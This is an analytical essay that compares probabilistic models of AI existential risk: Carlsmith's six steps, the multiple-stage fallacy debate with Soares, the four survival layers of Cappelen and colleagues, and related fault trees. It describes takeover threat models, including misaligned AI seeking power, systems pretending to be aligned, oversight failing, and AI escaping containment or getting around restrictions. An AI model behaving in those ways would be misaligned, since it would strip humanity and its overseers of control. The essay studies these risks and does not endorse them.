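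The estimate is reliable only if the teams search independently and all the hazards are about equally easy to find. Two teams with the same training will tend to find the same obvious hazards, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If both teams produced the same list of 20, the formula would estimate that no hazards were missing. A hazard that neither team can recognise doesn't affect the overlap, so the estimate would be the same whether there were one such hazard or fifty.

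## Carlsmith's six-step estimate and the objections to multiplying

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) estimates how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joe Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. His estimate is an AND structure with six steps, and all six inputs are his own credences.

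Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans to reach their objectives and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. If such a system is misaligned, meaning that it does not pursue the goals its designers or users intend, it might seek power over people because power would help it reach its own objectives.

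Each credence in the table assumes that all the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
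| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for most of these numbers. He leaves a 20% chance that the incentives are weak because collections of specialised systems might do the same work without planning or strategic awareness. He puts the chance that alignment is so hard below 50% because he expects testing to reveal many problems before deployment. But a system could pretend to be aligned, or a company under pressure from competitors could deploy one it had doubts about. He puts the step from a trillion dollars of damage to losing control of the world at 40% because the damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of that outcome. He says he hasn't thought very much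 about the last step.

He rounds the product to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit the six steps exactly. In May 2022 he raised his total to over 10%, without saying which credences had changed. Doubling the 40% for the loss of power would by itself raise the product to 10.3%. Being certain that people can build such systems by 2070 would raise it only to 7.9%.

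Carlsmith didn't put much weight on the exact figure. With low-end and high-end values for every step, his result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He also doubted in general that such a specific story about the future would turn out right, and tried to allow for this in his credences. They therefore already include a rough correction for model error, of unknown size.

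### One route and one deadline

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his six steps to get a 5% estimate for one route to catastrophe, in which misaligned AI systems seek power. The estimate excludes catastrophes caused by people misusing AI systems that work as intended, or by misaligned systems that don't seek power. He calls the product a lower bound even for power-seeking, because someone might, for example, build such a system out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives, or deploy one by accident.

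The model also has a deadline of 2070, so an AI takeover in 2071 would count as no catastrophe. Carlsmith says a later deadline would raise his numbers, but we can't tell from the six credences by how much.

An analyst can take the steps in any order, provided each credence is conditional on the steps before it, because P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(B) × P(A | B). Carlsmith's credence that alignment is difficult was 40% assuming strong incentives, but 35% in a three-step version he also published, which doesn't make that assumption. The 40% would therefore be wrong in a model without the incentives step. Together with his 80% for strong incentives, these figures imply a credence of 15% if the incentives are weak, since 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%.

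### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a set of mistakes that make a long list of steps look less probable than it is. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation at length and replies to it.

Yudkowsky mainly objects that people fail to condition each stage on the earlier ones. Even people who know they should do this tend to change their minds less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. They also forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage. And they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

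The table shows the result for someone who gives the same answer at every step.

| Number of steps | 50% each time | 80% each time | 95% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 86% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 41% | 81% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |

Yudkowsky's example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and put his chances at 2%, as quoted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015). Six stages at 50% each give roughly the same figure. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

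Trump's win alone doesn't show that 2% was too low, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50. The better criticism is that surviving the early stages would have been evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver thought. Suppose Trump had a 10% chance of being a strong candidate, who would survive each stage with probability 95%, and a 90% chance of being a weak one, who would survive each with probability 45%. Before the race starts, his chance of surviving any given stage is then 50%. But his chance of surviving all six is 8.1%, about five times the 1.6% from multiplying the 50% figures. If he survives the first five stages, he is probably a strong candidate, and his chance of surviving the sixth is 86%.

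Multiplying separate failure rates went wrong for the two backup pumps in the same way.

### Did it happen to Carlsmith?

Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, worried that Carlsmith's result came mostly from the number of steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares points out that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for Carlsmith's six steps and 12.5% for his three, and his 5% estimate lies between the two.

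The coincidence is weak evidence, because 3% or 10% would also have been between those figures. Carlsmith's answers also ranged from 40% to 95%, rather than all being close to 50%, and their product is more than three times what six answers of 50% would give.

Comparing the two versions of the argument is a better test. The three steps in the shorter version are that people can build the systems, that alignment is much harder than misalignment, and that deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe. Any future that satisfies all six of the original steps also satisfies these three, so the shorter version should give at least as high a probability. Carlsmith's credences of 65%, 35% and 20% give 4.6%, slightly less than the 5.1% from six steps. The inconsistency is small and in the opposite direction to the one Soares feared. But Carlsmith knew about the problem, had tried to keep his numbers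 consistent, and admitted that he had got used to thinking in six steps, so the closeness of his two estimates is not much of a check.

Soares also tried both versions. He gave the three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He gave the six steps 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. The longer version splits the last of the three steps into three parts, and his answers for those parts multiply to 90%, although he had given the whole step 95%. So the extra steps lowered his estimate even though he was watching for this mistake, but only by a factor of about 1.1.

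The gap between the two men is much larger. On the same six steps, Soares's total is 13 times Carlsmith's, and more than half of that gap (on a multiplicative scale) comes from their estimates of how hard alignment is and whether the damage would grow into a permanent loss of power. They disagree mainly about the inputs. Soares could answer that the six-step format pushed Carlsmith's inputs towards the middle, but Carlsmith attributed the difference to his being more optimistic about many things at once, including how easy alignment is and how well society would respond. He therefore gave "no" a substantial probability at several steps where Soares put "yes" above 90%.

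### Splitting a question shouldn't change the answer

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid however many there are. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

A coherent reasoner gets the same overall probability however an event is divided into steps. If four steps at 80% each give 41%, and the reasoner then divides them into ten smaller steps, the new probabilities must average about 91.5% to give 41% again. If someone still answers 80% for all ten steps and gets 11%, the error is in their answers rather than in the formula.

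Kaufman defended the method on these grounds after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a company would freeze his body and someone would later revive him. Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and he saw only one likely route to revival. He wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up. But he agreed that it's hard to imagine really having seen the earlier steps succeed, and considered this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. His first attempt also had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

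He still thought the method was probably good in general, and pointed out that businesses often estimate sales this way. They estimate what share of visitors will click on a product, what share of those will put it in a basket, and so on, and multiplying these shares predicts sales reasonably well. That is good evidence for the arithmetic, but a shop can count how many people who reached the basket went on to pay, while nobody can similarly count how often a trillion-dollar AI failure grows into a loss of human control.

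Carlsmith warns that an argument with fewer steps, or a direct guess at the conclusion's probability, can also mislead by hiding how much has to happen. He gives the example of a person who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Someone asked for a single probability might easily say one in a million, but the combination of events is far less likely than that. Some outcomes require many things to go one way, and listing those things helps people notice this.

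### What the experiments show

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, report that people often judge the same event more likely when its description spells out its components, and less likely when the components of the alternative are spelled out. Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997) asked one group to estimate the chance that a criminal trial would not end in a guilty verdict. They asked another group to estimate the chance of either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury, and that group's median answer was higher.

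Koehler, Brenner and Tversky write in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* that people generally judge a combined event to be less likely than the sum of their estimates for its non-overlapping parts.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent this. In one experiment, 32 men who had planned searches for missing people considered a fictional case. Those who first went through five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it. But in other experiments, listing atypical examples of a category made people judge the whole category less likely.

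These experiments split an event into alternative ways it could happen, while Carlsmith splits it into steps that must all happen. But each step could fail, so each one also gives a way for the catastrophe not to happen. With Carlsmith's numbers, there's a 35% chance that people can't build the systems by 2070, a 13% chance that they can but the incentives are weak, and a 31% chance that the incentives are strong but alignment isn't so hard. Failures at the three later steps add about 16%, bringing the chance of no catastrophe to 95%. If people exaggerate the probability of each way they are shown, a long list of steps will make catastrophe look too unlikely.

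These experimental results support Yudkowsky's suspicion, but they don't show how large the error is in a forecast like Carlsmith's, because the experiments mostly measured direct estimates of an outcome or its parts, while Carlsmith multiplied conditional credences. To measure the error, researchers could randomly assign forecasters to a short or a long version of the same argument and compare the overall probabilities. Events that resolve soon would give the clearest results, because researchers could also check which version was more accurate.

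### Soares turns the argument round

If people give too much weight to whatever is listed in detail, a long list of dangers should push a risk estimate in the opposite direction from a long list of steps. Soares published such a list of dangers in July 2022, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI within the lifetimes of people alive today above 90%.

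In Soares's model, survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. There has to be a way to use AGI to prevent the world's destruction, and a leading developer has to know of it and accept it. That developer needs enough time, which probably means being several years ahead or having only cautious rivals. Researchers must see every lethal problem in advance and solve much of the alignment problem without an AGI to study. Managers have to distinguish real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and nobody can leak the technology.

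Suppose survival has six such requirements, and each has an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are met. The chance of survival is then 26%, and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. Six steps to catastrophe at 80% each gave a 26% chance of catastrophe. A person who assigns 80% to every item can therefore get either answer, depending on whether the list is of requirements for survival or for catastrophe. To get a 26% chance of catastrophe from the survival list, they would have to assign 95% to each requirement.

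Giving the two models equal weight doesn't help. If a person gives the same answer to every question in both lists, the two results add up to 100%, so their average is 50% whatever that answer is.

Soares expected people to accuse him of making the same mistake in reverse, since his requirements are correlated. He agreed that if humanity is competent at one of these tasks, it will probably be competent at the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. But he thought such competence unlikely, and cited the US government's response to COVID-19 as evidence.

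Using the numbers from the election example, suppose there's a 10% chance that humanity is competent. If it is, it meets each of the six requirements with probability 95%, and if it isn't, with probability 45%. The probability of survival is then 8.1%, and about nine tenths of that comes from the competent case. Adding more requirements would lower the total only slowly, because a competent humanity would probably meet those too. Soares similarly says that listing more problems can't push his own estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

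As a reader commented under the post, Soares's argument is weaker where it assumes, without listing this as a premise, that an early misaligned AGI would almost certainly defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, answered that human intelligence is easy to surpass. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after playing against itself for about 72 hours. But Go has fixed rules, and the program could play millions of games without acting in the physical world. An analyst could reasonably add the AGI's success as a separate step and give it a probability below 100%.

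### Backups or requirements

The plant's operators didn't know whether they needed one working pump or all of them, and the choice between Carlsmith's model and Soares's involves the same uncertainty. In Carlsmith's model, any one obstacle that holds is enough to prevent catastrophe, whereas Soares's model requires all of them to hold.

An AND structure is right for an outcome if the outcome requires every step. Carlsmith checked his own list this way in his replies to Soares. Nearly any scenario in which AI ends human control includes advanced systems, more than a trillion dollars of damage and human loss of power, so those steps are safe to require. Strong incentives and hard alignment are less clearly necessary, because people might build dangerous systems despite weak incentives, or get alignment wrong even though it was easy. Carlsmith didn't think such cases made up close to half of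 the risk from power-seeking AI.

The survival list does worse on the same check. Soares himself says that some of the requirements can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor management. If two requirements each have an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of passing is 64% when both are necessary and 96% when either is enough.

In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares had illustrated this kind of argument with a shorter list of conditions for survival. Humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of, say, 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith replied that the result depends mostly on whether humanity needs all three. If it has even a 30% chance of surviving without all three, its overall chance rises to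 about 46%.

OR structures can also appear inside a single step. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. These advantages probably aren't independent, because speed and mathematical ability would both help less if science turns out to depend mainly on slow physical experiments. Combining several modest chances into a large one as if they were independent can therefore exaggerate the risk, just as a long list of steps can understate it.

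The most useful evidence would show whether people can recover from early failures. If they usually can, survival doesn't require avoiding every mistake. Carlsmith expects a good number of warnings before any AI failure does a trillion dollars of damage, and thinks that laws, product recalls and international agreements might follow. He points out that high-profile accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power.

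Soares expects few useful warnings, because he thinks an AI system that can do a trillion dollars of damage will probably be able to kill everyone then or soon after. He also expects governments to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with COVID-19. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but thought that an AI attack that killed 50 million people would cause a worldwide backlash. Soares agreed that it might, but said an attack of that size was unlikely because few systems would be able to do that much harm and no more.

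Carlsmith also suggested improving both kinds of list by making any underlying fact that drives several steps a step of its own. In the election example, the analyst would first estimate how likely it is that Trump is a strong candidate.

Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In the bad one, the credences for hard alignment, a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human power are 70%, 90% and 70%. In the good one, they are 10%, 40% and 10%. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures. Multiplying these averages by his other three credences gives 5.1%, but multiplying within each case and then averaging the results gives 11%. Ignoring one shared cause could therefore have halved the estimate. This doesn't correct Carlsmith's estimate, because he already meant his figures to be conditional.

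It's less clear what that shared cause would be. Carlsmith suggested fast AI progress and general incompetence, but he saw no strong reason why alignment should be harder in a world where society responds badly. The best link he could find was that someone who learned Yudkowsky had been right about alignment would have more reason to trust his other predictions, even if the events were unrelated.

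## Which ways of surviving and failing the model lists

Carlsmith lists the steps on one route to catastrophe, whereas *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) lists four ways humanity could survive. The paper's estimate depends on what that list includes. Critics have suggested more ways to survive, and ways to fail that none of the four would prevent.

### Four layers of protection

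Cappelen and colleagues treat the four ways as layers of protection, each of which is enough to save humanity.

| Layer | How humanity survives | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity | Developers have a lot of money and talent, and AI systems may help improve AI |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into such systems | Anyone who carries on while others stop gains an advantage |
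| Alignment | Powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity | AI systems and people compete for resources and control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that want to destroy humanity | Every safety tool can fail, and these would have to work for thousands of years |

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, one after another, where each coin may be biased. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads and is destroyed only if all four land tails, so destruction has an AND structure.

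They work through several imaginary people's credences in each layer's success, given that the earlier layers have failed.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
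| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |

For the alignment fan, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that reasonable disagreements about the layers produce very large disagreements about the total risk. They argue that every layer has serious problems, so the strong optimist's credences are inappropriate and the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

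The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's, but the paper mistakenly gives this as the ratio of their chances of survival. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99%, about three times the pessimist's 34%. The paper also gives a risk of 24% to 81% when each layer has a 5% to 25% chance of success, but the lower figure should be 32%.

Their 5% and Carlsmith's are estimates of different things, so the matching figures don't show agreement. Theirs covers a few thousand years, while his covers the period up to 2070. Their definition of destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include AI systems merely holding political power, which Carlsmith thought would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

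### How optimistic someone has to be

Cappelen and colleagues argue for the 5% as follows. Someone who thinks there is at most an 80% chance that a technical or cultural plateau saves humanity must accept at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk under 5%, this person must also believe there is at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works, which Cappelen and colleagues consider quite a strong attitude.

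The overall risk can be low even if no single layer is very likely to succeed. Two layers with a 50% chance of success each already give a 75% chance of survival. With four layers, the risk falls below 5% once each has about a 53% chance of success. It is 2.6% at 60% each and 0.8% at 70% each.

So rejecting the strong optimist's 90% isn't enough to reach 5%. For that, Cappelen and colleagues need the typical layer to be little better than a coin toss. Their objections to each layer support this, especially over thousands of years, but Cappelen and colleagues don't show how to turn them into numbers.

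### When one layer depends on another

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even someone with no opinion about any of the layers should put the risk above 6.25%. People will probably use AI to watch over AI, and this works only if the AI doing the watching is aligned. Grossi therefore splits oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two kinds as equally likely. If alignment has failed, only the second kind is left, so he cuts oversight's chance of success from 50% to 25%:

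0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

He then points out that a ban on powerful AI is also a crude form of oversight. That makes three kinds of oversight, and only one is left if both the ban and alignment have failed. Oversight's chance of working then falls from 50% to a third of that, or 16.7%, and the risk rises to 10.4%.

Grossi calls the first change "roughly a 33% increase", but going from 6.25% to 9.375% is an increase of 50%. (The difference is 33% of the new figure.)

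A more serious problem is that the derivation gives AI-based oversight two different probabilities. Grossi assumes that AI-based oversight occurs if and only if alignment does, so the two must have the same probability, which is 50% once both plateaus have failed. But Grossi also divides oversight's 50% equally between its two kinds, which gives AI-based oversight only 25%.

There are two obvious ways to repair this. The first is to give all oversight together a 50% chance. AI-based oversight already accounts for all of that 50%, so the other methods have no chance and the risk is 12.5%. The second is to give the other methods a 50% chance still, after alignment fails. The risk then stays at 6.25%, and the chance that some kind of oversight works is 75%. One could also give the other methods a 25% chance, which produces Grossi's 9.4%, but that is a new opinion and doesn't follow from having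 no opinion.

The three-way split fails for the same reason. If there is no technical plateau, a ban has a 50% chance of succeeding and alignment has a 50% chance if the ban fails, so there's a 75% chance that one of them succeeds. That is more than the 50% Grossi divides among all three kinds of oversight. His answer also depends on how many kinds he lists. With ten kinds, nine of which fail along with the earlier layers, the same method gives 11.9%. Grossi acknowledges that his argument relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them, and that this principle is controversial.

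Cappelen and colleagues ask for the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed. Someone who says 50% while imagining trustworthy AI guards has answered a different question and should lower the figure. How much lower depends on how well people could control AI systems without trusting any of them, which can't be determined from Grossi's arithmetic.

Working on one layer can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Without a disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the old technology and destroys humanity. Grossi describes the reverse, in which governments try to ban powerful AI after a frightening accident and research funding dries up. Someone builds a powerful system anyway, mostly by letting it improve itself, and the methods for controlling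 it are out of date.

The formula can allow for both stories, but it has only one number for how well oversight works without a lasting ban. That number has to be an average over futures in which nobody tried a ban and futures in which a ban collapsed.

### Other ways to survive

The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested a survival story in which there are many superhuman AI systems and the aligned ones restrain the misaligned ones. In a reply to critics published in December 2025, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story. They argue that it offers hope because a single system with some chance of being aligned leaves humanity with everything or nothing, whereas if there are many systems, the fraction that are aligned equals that chance, and they all bargain, humanity can expect to keep roughly that fraction of the world's resources.

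But the systems might fight instead of bargaining. Misaligned systems might also find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around, or the aligned ones might be less capable. If the fifth layer has a 20% chance of working after the others fail, the moderate optimist's estimate falls from 6.25% to 5%.

Dung argued more broadly that there may be other survival stories nobody has thought of, so the model gives only an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. The host can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter as reasons the friend might not come, and it would be odd if the friend stayed away for some other reason.

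The comparison is circular. People know why friends skip parties because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI.

In their original paper, Cappelen and colleagues suggested that an analyst could add a catch-all for "other survival stories". Grossi gives the catch-all a 50% chance of saving humanity, which lowers the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. He then supposes that we discover four equally possible stories inside it, each with a 50% chance of failing, which lowers the risk to 0.39%. He concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or even a range, and that any estimate of the risk can only be conditional on the catch-all.

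In the second step, Grossi raises the catch-all from 50% to 94%, because four independent routes with a 50% chance each have a 94% chance of saving humanity between them. Splitting the original 50% equally among four routes, without changing the total, would give each about 16%. If people really did discover four promising routes, the estimated risk should fall, because the discovery would be new evidence.

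So the example doesn't show that the 50% was meaningless. Grossi's claim that nobody can calibrate it is better supported. To show how badly people foresee what a technology will do, he notes that the steam engine began as a way to pump water out of mines, and that Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones. He adds that the unknown routes might affect the known layers in ways nobody can predict.

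An analyst can still follow his advice by including the catch-all as an explicit term. If *c* is the chance that something unlisted saves humanity after all four layers fail, the moderate optimist's risk is 6.25% × (1 − *c*), and readers can choose their own *c*.

### Ways to fail that the layers don't prevent

Adding a catch-all for unlisted ways of surviving can only lower the estimate. The model may also omit ways for humanity to fail even when one of the layers holds, and including those would raise the estimate.

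One example is deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist group using an obedient AI system to design a deadly virus. Aligning the system with its users' intentions wouldn't help, because the users intend the harm. Looking for AI systems with destructive goals might not help either, because the goal belongs to the group. Cappelen and colleagues deal with this by defining a technical plateau as a world where AI is too weak to destroy humanity even with a terrorist's help. This definition makes a plateau less likely, but it doesn't make the later layers better at stopping terrorists.

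*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts these futures by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who did. The five pathways are unintended deaths and intentional killing by a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system, and humanity has to prevent all of them. If each had an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, the total chance would be 9.6%. Three of the five involve human killers, whom Carlsmith's model excludes. *TASRA* (2023) similarly sorts harms from AI into six types, including harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible.

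Sorting by yes-or-no questions guarantees that every possible catastrophe has a place on the list. Even an accident that nobody has imagined belongs under "unintended", but the sorting doesn't help anyone think of that accident.

Harm might also build up slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have withstood causes a collapse it can't recover from. These harms include misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and damage to political and economic stability.

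Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, applies this to the four layers. She argues that a technical plateau wouldn't make humanity safe, because AI systems that never improved past it could still do this kind of damage if people used them everywhere. She compares this to a financial crisis in which banks gradually reduced their cash reserves. For years, any bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures didn't lead to stricter rules. She thinks accidents are less likely to bring about a ban when the risk is accumulative, for the same reason.

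The comparison with financial crises shows how a system can look healthy until it suddenly fails. It is weaker evidence for an existential catastrophe, because economies have recovered from such crises. Kasirzadeh describes a possible pathway without estimating its probability.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say their model already covers slow extinction. They argue that if fairly weak AI systems wiped out humanity over hundreds of years, those systems were powerful enough to do so, and the world was never on a technical plateau. This argument is consistent, but it depends entirely on how they define a technical plateau.

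Suppose the moderate optimist expects AI to stop short of superintelligence in half of all futures, and in a tenth of those, weaker AI slowly causes a collapse unless something stops it. Under the strict definition, the chance of a plateau falls from 50% to 45%. If each of the other three layers still works half the time, the total risk rises only to 6.9%. But a ban on more powerful AI doesn't affect weaker systems already in use everywhere, and detecting hostile systems doesn't help if none of them is hostile. If none of the three layers stops a slow collapse, the total risk is 11.25%.

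Vredenburgh also argued that the list of bad outcomes should include a future in which people survive with extremely low wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues accept that they left this out but doubt that including it would add much. They see no clear reason why AI systems that pushed people down to subsistence by competing for resources would stop there.

The table shows how the moderate optimist's 6.25% changes when the model adds a catch-all for unlisted ways of surviving and another for unlisted ways of failing. The columns give the chance that an unlisted route destroys humanity even though at least one layer holds.

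| Chance that something unlisted saves humanity if all four layers fail | No unlisted way to fail | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3% | 7.2% | 10.9% | 15.6% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 6.6% | 10.3% | 15.0% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 7.8% | 12.5% |

The catch-all for failure matters more than the catch-all for survival because it applies to the 94% of futures in which at least one layer holds, rather than the 6% in which every layer fails. A 3.3% chance of an unlisted failure cancels a 50% chance of an unlisted rescue. The four-layer estimate is therefore an upper bound on the risk from AI only if the model includes every way to fail.

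### A fault tree with catch-alls throughout

An earlier paper, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), contains a much more detailed fault tree for one route to catastrophe. In its scenario, people build a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans. The AI then gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe.

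The top of the tree has an AND structure with six conditions:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody creates a seed AI.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

These roughly match the four layers, except that Barrett and Baum split alignment in two and add deterrence. As with Carlsmith's steps, someone who answered 50% every time would get a lower result just because the list is longer.

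Lower in the model, many of the conditions split into alternatives. A seed AI might have a new design, or it might be an emulation of a whole human brain, which would require scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running it. Barrett and Baum add catch-alls at several levels, such as "other seed AI" and "other failure". For each approach to making the AI's goals safe, they list five kinds of failure, including a flawed theory and interference by an adversary, and each can occur before or during self-improvement. Any one of these ten events would make that approach fail. If they are independent and each has a 5% chance of occurring, the approach has about a 40% chance of failing.

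Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They also marked uncertainty about the model's structure, drawing a gate labelled "AND/OR?" where it wasn't clear whether one failed safety measure would be enough or all of them had to fail. With four independent measures that each have a 50% chance of failing, the result is 6.25% if all must fail and 94% if one failure is enough.

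They didn't mark every such place. They write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people can't contain the resulting superintelligence. In the next sentence, they describe the same event as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* escaping containment. If each failure has a 50% probability, the first reading gives 75% and the second gives 25%, a threefold difference in the probability of the whole catastrophe. The second reading fits their definition of containment better, since either measure alone would keep the AI from gaining its advantage.

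The catch-all branches make the tree more complete than most, but only for catastrophes caused by a self-improving superintelligence. The top of the tree excludes slow collapses and terrorist attacks that use a weaker system, so neither fits under "other seed AI".

### What a model needs before it can test an argument

All these models combine a probability for something like "alignment fails" with other probabilities. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would need in order to test the reasons for expecting such a failure.

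They illustrate the idea with a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle the disagreement, however precise its numbers are. A useful model may be inaccurate in other ways, but it has to include a moving Moon and the rocket's travel time.

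Kovarik and colleagues consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. They break a typical argument for it into four premises and work out what a model must contain for each one.

| Premise | What the model needs | Example of a model that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas like "happiness" are hard to define formally | Such ideas must not be basic building blocks of the model | The AI chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
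| An AI with a badly specified goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can serve as a resource | The AI can change or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference centre full of objects that do nothing |
| Extreme disruption kills people, who depend on their bodies and environment | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A simulated world with no link between events and people's wellbeing |
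| A powerful enough AI can get round any restriction | At least one way to get round restrictions, as listed below | An AI whose restrictions exist outside its world, where it can't touch them |

The last premise requires the model to have at least one of four features: other agents or powerful processes that respond flexibly to what the AI does, an AI that can copy itself, restrictions that are part of the AI's world, or possibilities the AI's designers didn't know about.

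Kovarik and colleagues add two general conditions. First, somebody must have designed or chosen the model as a reasonably accurate picture of the problem. Second, an outstanding team of experts must be able to find nearly the best strategy for each goal and prove that it is. Some simple versions of poker meet the second condition, but the real world doesn't. Meeting each of the other conditions complicates the model, which makes proofs harder. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that the dynamics behind the risk might be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

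These conditions are useful for ruling models out, but meeting them doesn't make a model good. They also come from one argument about an AI that can optimise without limit, so they don't cover misuse or slow collapse. Nor do they help estimate what a real system of limited ability would do.

The four-layer model treats alignment as a single event with an assigned probability. It can show how someone's opinion about alignment affects their total probability, but it can't test whether the opinion is right. The same is true of Carlsmith's six steps, and would be true of Barrett and Baum's tree if someone assigned probabilities to its events.

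"Invisible" may be too strong, though, because Kovarik and colleagues say that an environment too complicated for proofs could still be useful for experiments. Researchers could, for example, test whether AI systems get around restrictions in a simulated world. They can't safely test the extinction hypothesis itself, and Kovarik and colleagues warn that even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which increases the risk if there is one.

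## Time, competing events and growth curves

The only date in Carlsmith's six steps is a deadline of 2070, and the four layers of protection have no dates at all. Yet the risk can depend on which of two events happens first. If people discover in 2050 how to keep AI permanently safe, the discovery would prevent a takeover in 2060 but would come too late to prevent one in 2040.

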